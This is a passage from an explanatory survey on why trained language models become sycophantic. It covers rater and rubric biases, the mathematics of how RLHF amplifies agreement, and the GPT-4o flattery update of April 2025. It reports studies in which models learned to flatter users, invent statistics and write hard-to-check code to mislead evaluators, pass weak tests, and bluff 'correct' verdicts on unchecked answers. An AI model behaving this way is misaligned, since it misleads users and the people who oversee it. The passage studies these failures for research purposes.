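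Users are often right, so this result doesn't show that raters reward sycophancy. A second experiment therefore used 266 misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers did not hold these misconceptions, so the experiment tested whether they could recognise a bad argument, not whether they liked being agreed with.

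The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, showed similar weaknesses. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the agreeing answer to the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it preferred the agreeing answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. However, Sharma and colleagues had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts with the help of another reward model, while the bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% may reflect detail and polish as much as agreement.

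#### Separating appropriate from inappropriate agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used three datasets to examine whether raters reward agreement even when the user is wrong. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena users voted on answers to their own requests. Community Alignment, which aims to capture diverse values, was produced by annotators in five countries. Across 41,783 instances, the language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged whether the user's claims were valid and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

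The margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column, calculated from the other figures, leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) | How often the more agreeable answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
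| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate, but there were important exceptions.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
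| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters generally like agreement. Their conclusion seems right for Community Alignment and mostly right for HH-RLHF. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because the margin there was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. One likely reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves. Someone who has just defended their conduct in a quarrel has a personal stake in the verdict, unlike a paid annotator. But the datasets also contain different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

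The researchers also counted how often an answer agreed when it should have challenged the user. Preferred answers did this slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These differences look negligible partly because in 80 to 87% of pairs both answers did it or neither did. When only one answer did it, raters preferred that answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The 55% in Chatbot Arena matches the earlier example of a 0.20 score gap, but here the answers could also differ in length, tone and quality.

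Raters also dislike answers that challenge a sound claim. When only one of two answers in Chatbot Arena did this, it won 26% of the time. Voters penalized unwarranted correction much more than they rewarded unwarranted agreement, which counts in their favour.

#### How far to trust the grading

The grader was a language model, and its verdicts only partly matched those of other models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview flagged inappropriate agreement in 42.1% of the answers that all three graders judged, compared with 32.2% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 30.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer in a pair was more agreeable in only 54 to 61% of cases, though much of the disagreement was over whether the pair was tied. The overall margin was still positive in every dataset with every grader, between 7 and 11 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and between 1.5 and 3.4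 for Community Alignment. The direction of the overall result is therefore fairly secure, but the exact margins for particular kinds of claim are less certain.

Three graders can also share a mistake. If all of them had learned from their training text that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, they would mark agreement with that claim as appropriate, and the study would miss sycophancy about popular falsehoods, where it matters most.

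#### When good ratings teach the wrong lesson

Even raters who usually reward agreement only when it is appropriate can produce a biased reward model. Suppose that 80% of users' claims are valid, and that raters choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time when the claim is valid and 40% of the time when it is not. A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones learns the average, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, which gives agreement a bonus of about 0.58 (the log-odds of 64%). It applies this bonus even to invalid claims, where raters usually preferred the correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same concern about datasets with many valid claims and suggest rebalancing the data before training, which would help only if someone can tell which claims are valid.

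### Automated judges and their rubrics

Developers often replace human raters with a language model that grades answers according to a rubric, a written list of criteria. This removes fatigue, but the rubric can itself bias grades towards answers that agree with the user. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 labels from a catalogue of values seen in real conversations with AI. They selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric favoured answers that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric discouraged awkward corrections, even of plain factual errors.

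Each value also had an opposite rubric, which told the judge to prioritise the reverse. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small openly available model, with each rubric for 1,000 steps. They then gave every copy 3,328 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. On average, the copies agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time after training with the rubrics that emphasised a value, 36.9% after training with the opposite rubrics, and 37.9% after training with a neutral one. For all 20 values, the rubric that emphasised the value led to more inappropriate agreement than its opposite. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 percentage points.

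These results show that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers picked the values because they expected them to cause problems, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. They also tested only one small model. The neutral figure shows that most of its inappropriate agreement did not depend on these rubrics.

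The wording of a rubric matters because a value like supportiveness can mean different things. If a pianist thinks that knuckle cracking has ruined her hands, being supportive could mean agreeing with her or telling her that the X-ray studies are reassuring. Developers can read a rubric and rewrite it to reward the second kind of support, which is harder to do with the preferences of a crowd of raters. But the judge applying the rubric would still need to know what the studies found.

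## How training on ratings enlarges the raters' biases

When raters choose the agreeing answer over an otherwise equal one 55% of the time, an accurate reward model scores the agreeing answer about 0.20 higher. A model trained against those scores can go from agreeing 40% of the time to 83%, well past the raters' 55%, because training multiplies the score gap before turning it back into probabilities.

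### How scores become answers

If developers trained a model for score alone, it would end up giving whichever answer the reward model rates highest, however odd. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. For each request, training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

average score − (1/β) · Σ π(y) log (π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of answer y. The sum measures how far the new probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the optimisation. This problem has a standard exact solution:

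π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(β r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the answer's score and Z is the average of e^(β r) over the original model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. The notation follows Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Many other papers use β for the size of the penalty, which is the inverse, so a strength of 10 here is a β of 0.1 there.

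If two kinds of answer differ in score by a fixed gap, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring kind by e^(β × gap), where β is the strength of the training. A model that agrees with the user 40% of the time has odds of agreeing of 2 to 3. If agreeing answers score 0.20 higher, training at a strength of 5 multiplies those odds by 2.7, which raises the rate of agreement to about 64%. A strength of 10 multiplies them by 7.4, which raises the rate to about 83%.

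| Agreement before training | After, at strength 5 | After, at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 65% | 83% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Real training only approximates the formula, because the reward model is trained on limited data and the algorithm stops early. The table therefore shows only the direction and rough size of the effect.

Developers can also use the reward model without further training, by drawing several answers and returning the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, depends only on the order of the scores. If agreeing answers always score 0.20 higher than corrections and nothing else affects the score, the system returns a correction only when every answer it drew is a correction. With four draws and an initial agreement rate of 40%, it agrees 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the time, and a gap of 0.01 would give the same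 result. In practice, other differences between answers also affect their scores, so a small gap determines which answer is returned less often than a large one does.

### When a behaviour grows

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let g(y) measure some behaviour in an answer, for example 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average g after − average g before = Cov(g, e^(β r)) / Z

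The covariance is taken over the original model's answers. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights than answers that don't, and training makes the behaviour more common exactly when the covariance is positive. The theorem doesn't require raters to want the behaviour, or even to notice it.

For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the change equals

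p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the behaviour's share before training, m₁ is the average weight of the answers that show it, and m₀ is the average weight of the others. In the 40% example at a strength of 10, m₁ is 7.44, m₀ is 1 and Z is 3.58, so the change is 0.24 × 6.44 / 3.58 = 0.43, or 43 percentage points.

Training barely changes a model that is already sure of its answer, because the factor p(1 − p) is then close to zero. It is 0.24 when the model agrees 40% of the time and 0.001 when it agrees once in a thousand answers. Training can only reweight answers that the model gives, and a model that is sure of the right answer almost never agrees with the wrong one. Shapira and colleagues conclude that firm knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification. That is right in percentage points, but at a strength of 10 the rare agreeing answers still become about seven times as common,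 which could matter for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Firm errors are also hard to correct. If a model agrees with the knuckle claim 99% of the time and raters favour the correction by the same 0.20, it will still agree 93% of the time after training at that strength.

With weak optimisation, only average scores matter, so agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average. With strong optimisation, a few exceptional answers can determine whether it grows. Suppose that agreeing answers all score 1, while corrections score 0 in 19 cases out of 20 and 3 in the other. At an optimisation strength of 1, agreement rises from 40% to 48%. At a strength of 2, it falls to 19%, because the rare corrections that score 3 now make up most of the model's answers. Agreement can also fall under weak optimisation and rise under strong optimisation, if a few agreeing answers score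 exceptionally well. A developer who tests a lightly trained model can therefore misjudge what further training will do.

### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from benchmarks including TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

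On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the remaining prompts, the scores favoured the correction. The two instructions may also have produced different styles, which could explain some of the gap, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. Answers written to support the user probably sound warmer and more assertive.

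The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They applied best-of-N to a separate model and measured how often the selected answer agreed with the user. As the number of draws increased, agreement rose on prompts where the scores favoured it and fell on the others. The same model also agreed more often after reinforcement learning than before, although a single comparison is weak evidence. The best-of-N result is more convincing because the researchers had measured the gaps on answers from other models.

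#### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops agreement from growing. On prompts where the user is wrong, the developer subtracts from every agreeing answer

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the running example, λ is 0.20 at any strength, which exactly cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 40%. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group, so training can still make both agreements and corrections clearer or better written. Of all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, it changes the trained model least.

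The researchers did not test this method, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The method is limited in practice because it preserves any sycophancy the model already had and requires someone to identify which answers agree with the user and which users are wrong.

### The Price equation

Biologists developed the same mathematics decades earlier. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next, whether or not that trait is selected for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for language models.

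Let s(y) be how much of a trait answer y shows, and let T be the average of s over the model's answers. One training step changes the probability of each answer from P_old(y) to P_new(y), and ω(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y) is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. If E is an average over the old model's answers, then any average over the new model's answers equals the same average under E with each answer weighted by ω. So

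T_new − T_old = E[ω · s_new] − E[s_old]

= E[ω · s_old] − E[s_old] + E[ω · (s_new − s_old)]

= Cov(ω, s_old) + E[ω · (s_new − s_old)]

The last line holds because the new probabilities add up to 1, which makes the average of ω equal to 1.

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when animals with more of the trait leave more offspring, or when training makes a model's answers with more of the trait more probable. The other term, transmission, is the change in the trait from parent to offspring, such as children growing taller than their parents because they eat better. For a model, transmission means that the same answer scores differently on the trait after the update.

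For sycophancy, the transmission term is zero, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends only on the words of the request and the answer. The term can be nonzero for traits that researchers measure in a model's activations, because an update can change how the model represents an idea even when the model still uses the same words. Shapira's theorem is the selection term for a single large step from the original model to the fully trained one, with ω = e^(β r) / Z.

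Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but selection changes it anyway. They first tested for hitchhiking in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where the reward depended only on a hidden quality score. A trait with no effect on the reward became more common if it was found more often among good answers, and less common if it was found more often among bad ones. They also followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it trained on arithmetic word problems. Generally, features associated with correct answers at the start became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes (correlation 0.98).

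The close match is less informative than it seems, because the equation is an identity that holds for any change in probabilities. Computing ω requires the updated model, so the equation can show that selection accounts for a change that has already happened, but it cannot forecast the next one. The researchers also kept the layers below the measured features fixed. This made transmission zero by design, so its size in ordinary training remains unknown.

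### Sycophancy from a correct reward

Soubki and colleagues ran one experiment without raters. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small openly available model, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6, with four options. Each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B", except for one set of models trained without hints. The researchers varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%. The model earned a reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. Each model went through 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update, and the researchers repeated every condition three times.

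For the test, they wrote 512 questions and paired each with two different wrong hints, one at a time. They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another. A model that ignores the hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

| Hints right during training | What the model did with wrong hints afterwards |
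|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | Changing the hint had almost no effect |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | Followed almost every one |

The reward was always accurate and never favoured agreement. But the model could write at most 16 tokens, which left almost no room to work out the product. When hints were right half the time, copying them earned a reward 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Copying was therefore a good strategy in training, but it failed when every hint was wrong. Hints that were right 25% of the time carried no information, and the model learned to ignore them. Hints that were right 10% of the time were slightly useful, because a model that avoided the suggested option and guessed among the other three would be right 30% of the time. The models evidently didn't learn this, perhaps because the gain over guessing is so small.

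The result is hard to classify by the counterfactual test. A hint that is right half the time is evidence, and a learner who can't do the sum should give it some weight. The model's mistake was to give the hints too much weight and to keep following them in a setting where they had become worthless. Assistants may face a similar situation. Users are right about most of what they tell an assistant, so deferring to them can raise the average reward even when the reward is perfectly accurate. A larger model that could solve the problems would gain less from copying the hints, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in commercial assistants.

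### Why training on scores makes models overconfident

The hint experiment also shows a loss of calibration. Suppose a model can't do the arithmetic and sees a hint that is right half the time. Its calibrated probabilities are 50% for the suggested option and about 17% for each of the three others. The pretraining loss would be lowest at exactly these probabilities. But a model that samples its answers from them is right only 0.5 × 0.5 + 3 × (1/6 × 1/6) = 33% of the time, whereas one that always gives the suggested option is right 50% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of the best guess towards 100%, however poor the guess. In the condition with hints that were right half the time, the trained models came close to that extreme. The researchers had used no penalty for moving away from the original model, which would have counteracted this push.

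Preference training has the same tendency at a finite strength. Suppose a pretrained model gives the knuckle claim a probability of 60%, and 60% of raters prefer the answer that makes it. The score gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. At a strength of 5, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶ = 11.4, and the trained model makes the claim 92% of the time. Sampling from the pretrained model at a temperature of one sixth would give the same result. Training therefore builds into the model the conformist bias that low temperatures add during sampling, so a user still gets it at a temperature of 1.

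OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the probabilities the pretrained model gave to answers on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often those answers were right, and that the match was much worse after the later stages of training. Users seldom see these probabilities.

Users see how confident an answer sounds, and raters' tastes affect that directly. In the earlier example where one rater in ten looked up the arthritis claim, the hedged answer won 46% of comparisons and scored 0.16 lower than the confident one. A model that hedges half the time before training would hedge 17% of the time after training at a strength of 10, even though the X-ray evidence is no stronger. Developers can counteract this with training that scores a model's stated confidence against what turns out to be true.

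### Training that makes errors harder to catch

If raters approve of answers that look right, training should make wrong answers look better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and one from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, another model wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this reward because people checking programs in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

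The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and access to the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' accuracy, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
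|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely increased. The false-positive rate in the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. With the specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They worked at least as hard as before, since readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers wrote slightly more tests for the trained model.

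The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one case it invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and less likely to contain the mistakes evaluators look for first. One of its programs passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

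Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether the answer was correct or the program passed every test. On 160 of the original 250 questions per task, accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased far less than with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the reward did not encourage good explanations. This comparison suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

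#### What a re-examination found

It is now unclear how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage. The model being trained saw fewer than 500 tokens of each passage, although the full passages averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Neither the model nor its judge could usually tell which answer was right, so the model could raise its score mainly by being persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

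They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer base model, allowing room for reasoning, and giving both the model and the judge the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the training with the specific reward model. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut off, but they write in the LessWrong version of their post that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

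In the same post, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check long sources. The second argument is partly convincing, since many raters judge answers without opening a source. But a rater who skims a passage still knows more than a judge who never receives it, and Wen and colleagues' paper had presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning the missing passages. The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Training makes a model more accurate when the judge can see the evidence and more persuasive when it can't. It remains unclear where commercial rating falls between these extremes. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in a commercial product trained on its users'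 feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known commercial case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

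Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company had found this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can reverse the direction of training, even when the primary signal stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that the primary signal scores agreement with a mistaken user 0.10 lower than a correction, and that the added thumbs signal scores it 0.50 higher. With weights of 90% and 10%, the combined gap is −0.04, and at a strength of 10 a model that starts at 40% agreement falls to 31%. With weights of 70% and 30%, the gap is +0.08, and agreement rises to 60%.

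The checks before release did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI told testers to focus on tone and style but gave them no specific instructions about sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because of good results in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions. These tests could hardly have exposed the problem because, like the thumbs signal, they measured whether users liked single answers.

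OpenAI is describing its own mistake, and its account includes no measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the update's other changes. The account is still credible, partly because it is unflattering to the company and partly because it agrees with the theory. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can press the thumbs-up button seconds after being told she is right, but she may need months to find out that she was wrong.

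## Training and testing against real outcomes

Checking whether an answer is right takes time and effort, which a learner can avoid by copying someone else. Copying works as long as enough others still check for themselves. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, modeled what happens when too few do.

### Why imitation needs someone who checks

Rogers imagined a species whose members learn in one of two ways. Individual learners examine the world for themselves, at some risk, as when a rat tries an unfamiliar food. Imitators copy a random member of the previous generation.

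Suppose that individual learners are always right, that a share s of the population imitates, and that the world changes with probability u per generation, which makes every old answer wrong. An imitator is right only if the world has stayed the same and the person she copied was right. That person was either an individual learner, with probability 1 − s, or another imitator, who was right with probability q. Once q has settled down,

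q = (1 − u) · ((1 − s) + s · q)

and solving for q gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − s) / (1 − (1 − u)s)

With a 10% chance of change per generation, the results are:

| Share who imitate | Imitators who are right | Whole population who are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 82% | 91% |
| 90% | 47% | 53% |
| 99% | 8% | 9% |

Accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply, because most imitators end up copying other imitators, and the world may change again with each extra step. Rogers's own version is a little less harsh, because it has only two possible answers and either is equally likely to be right after a change. His formula therefore gives the imitators' advantage over guessing, and with 99% imitation they would be right 54% of the time. The harsher version, in which a change makes every old answer wrong, appears in *Model 18*, an online tutorial on the evolution of social learning.

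Imitation spreads anyway because it takes less effort than learning individually. If a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of individual learning subtracts 0.4, an individual learner is left with 0.6. Imitators do better than that until they make up 83% of the population, when their accuracy has fallen to 60%. From then on nobody gains by switching, and the average payoff is 0.6, the same as if nobody had ever copied. This result is known as Rogers's paradox.

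Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, replied that a learner can copy first and investigate only if the copied answer fails. If everyone in the example does this, everyone ends up right, and they investigate only in the one generation in ten when the world changes. Investigating reduces the payoff by 0.4, so the average payoff rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda found that this strategy always beats pure imitation and usually beats individual learning. It remains competitive unless copying is very inaccurate, the world changes very fast, or copying reduces the payoff much more than investigating does. Boyd and Richerson had earlier proposed the reverse order, in which people investigate first and copy if they learn nothing, as *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?* (2020) recounts.

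Both replies assume that learners can recognise failure. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) make this assumption explicit in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*. Their critical learners can tell that a copied behaviour doesn't suit the environment without knowing which behaviour would, yet pure imitation still did best in some conditions. The assumption is reasonable for food, since someone who copies a bad choice of mushroom gets sick, but much less reasonable for the knuckle claim. A pianist who believes the claim will probably have healthy hands whether or not she stops cracking her knuckles, so she is unlikely to learn from the outcome that the claim is wrong.

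Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, applied Rogers's reasoning to a line of language models, each of which trains partly on its predecessor's output. The share of facts that the line holds settles at

q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) · σ · (1 − u))

where φ is the chance that fresh human text supplies a fact and σ is the chance that copying preserves it. With perfect copying, this equals Rogers's figure for the whole population, and fresh text plays the part of the individual learners. If φ and u are both 0.1, the models hold 53% of the facts. If copying also loses a tenth of them each time, they hold 37%.

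Le tested this with OPT-125m, a small model, and 2,000 invented facts that changed at a set rate. As the rate rose, accuracy fell and outdated answers became more common. For all but the most frequent facts, the formula predicted both to within 0.03 on average, using values of φ and σ measured while the facts stayed fixed. Models that started from their predecessor's parameters retained more facts when the facts stayed fixed, but gave more outdated answers when they changed.

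A machine can also do the checking. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, paid 1,155 people to collect points by choosing a path through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the richest links. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered it, but a program that had practised on 1,000 networks, with points as its reward, found it easily. The researchers put three such programs in the first generation of each of 15 other groups, and people in later generations chose whom to copy after seeing the candidates' average scores. The strategy survived to the fifth and last generation in nine of these groups. In a simulation, the machines' lasting benefit disappeared when agents copied at random, so it depended on people copying high scorers, which they could do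 only if they could see the scores.

### What a verifiable reward can check

A verifiable reward gives a language model something like this practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main ways software can check a model's work: verifying mathematics symbolically, running tests on code, checking formal proofs, looking up factual answers in a database, and recording who won a game. It argues that such rewards avoid the errors of a reward model and can fail only by accepting an incorrect solution.

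Some of these checks depend more on human opinion than others. A proof checker examines the proof itself, while a database look-up only compares the model's answer with one somebody wrote down, so training on it is closer to imitation. If the database says that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the model gets no reward for reporting the X-ray studies that contradict it.

The same limit applies when developers check longer answers against documents. VeriScore, one of the methods compared in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), splits an answer into separate claims, finds relevant passages for each, and has a language model judge whether the passages support it. *KnowRL* (2025) adds a reward for factual accuracy in the steps of a model's reasoning. Such rewards should discourage a model from inventing facts, such as a date of birth, because no passage will support them, but they don't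 protect against imitative falsehoods that the passages repeat.

Even a test of the real thing can be one-sided. A failed test proves that a program has a bug, but no number of passed tests proves that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what this does to training. They asked small models whether Python functions were correct. If a model answered "buggy", it had to give an input on which the function fails, and it earned a reward r if a checker confirmed the failure. If it answered "correct", it earned b without any check. For a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b, while an honest attempt pays r only with probability p, the model's success rate at finding such inputs. To a first approximation, honesty survives if

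p · r / b > 1

One of the models found a valid input 73.5% of the time before this training (p = 0.735), so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked answer. Across experiments on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above the threshold collapsed, which the researchers define as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. Runs below it usually collapsed unless the model improved quickly enough to raise p. Rewarding honesty too heavily also caused errors. At three times the threshold, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of the correct functions correct.

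In one of the logic tasks, a simple classifier fitted before the training could still recover the right answer from the activations of a model that had learned to bluff, so the reward had changed the model's answers without erasing the information. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unchecked answers, so their experiment shows when bluffing arises but not how often commercial training causes it. Even a complete check isn't a full safeguard, because rewarding correctness can still train a model to defer, as the experiment with arithmetic hints showed.

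Many beliefs can't be checked during a training run. A trial of the long-term effects of knuckle cracking would take decades, nobody can repeat a historical event, and people disagree about what would settle a moral question. Verifiable rewards can improve these beliefs only indirectly, by teaching the model habits that carry over from questions that can be checked.

### How far the gains carry over

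Habits do carry over between fields where answers can be checked. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, almost none of which involved programming, and its score on the programming test HumanEval rose by 24.4 points from 58.5%. But checking the answers may contribute less to such gains than this result suggests. Another copy was trained with a reward model for ordinary chat, which was never shown a correct answer. On a mathematics test, that copy improved from 71.6% to 79.2%, while the copy trained on checked mathematics improved from 71.6% to 79.8%. One explanation is that both kinds of training draw out reasoning that the model could already do.

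The evidence of transfer to other factual claims is much weaker. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% on HotpotQA, but only from 53.3% to 53.9% on six other sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. Training on mathematics improved transfer somewhat more, raising accuracy on five mostly factual sets from 47.8% to 52.5%.

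Small gains are unsurprising, since better reasoning can help a model combine facts it has but can't supply a fact it never read. None of these sets concentrates on popular falsehoods, so they don't show whether training on mathematics would make a model less likely to repeat the knuckle claim. It might, if the model learned to examine an argument before accepting its conclusion.

### Rewarding honest confidence

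*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that rewarding correct answers gives models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain. The hint experiment showed how this makes them overconfident. A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. It scores stated probabilities so that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

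Suppose that an answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

In general, if c is the stated confidence and h the real chance of being right,

average penalty = (c − h)² + h(1 − h)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is lowest when c equals h.

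Used alone, this penalty has a loophole. A model can give an answer that it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and pay nothing. Damani and colleagues therefore combine it with the ordinary reward:

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. With honest confidence, the average reward is h − h(1 − h) = h². An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49, one with a 20% chance earns 0.04, and a deliberate error earns 0, so the model should still give its best answer. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the penalty is the logarithmic loss used in pretraining, an honest 50% answer earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, and the deliberate error wins.

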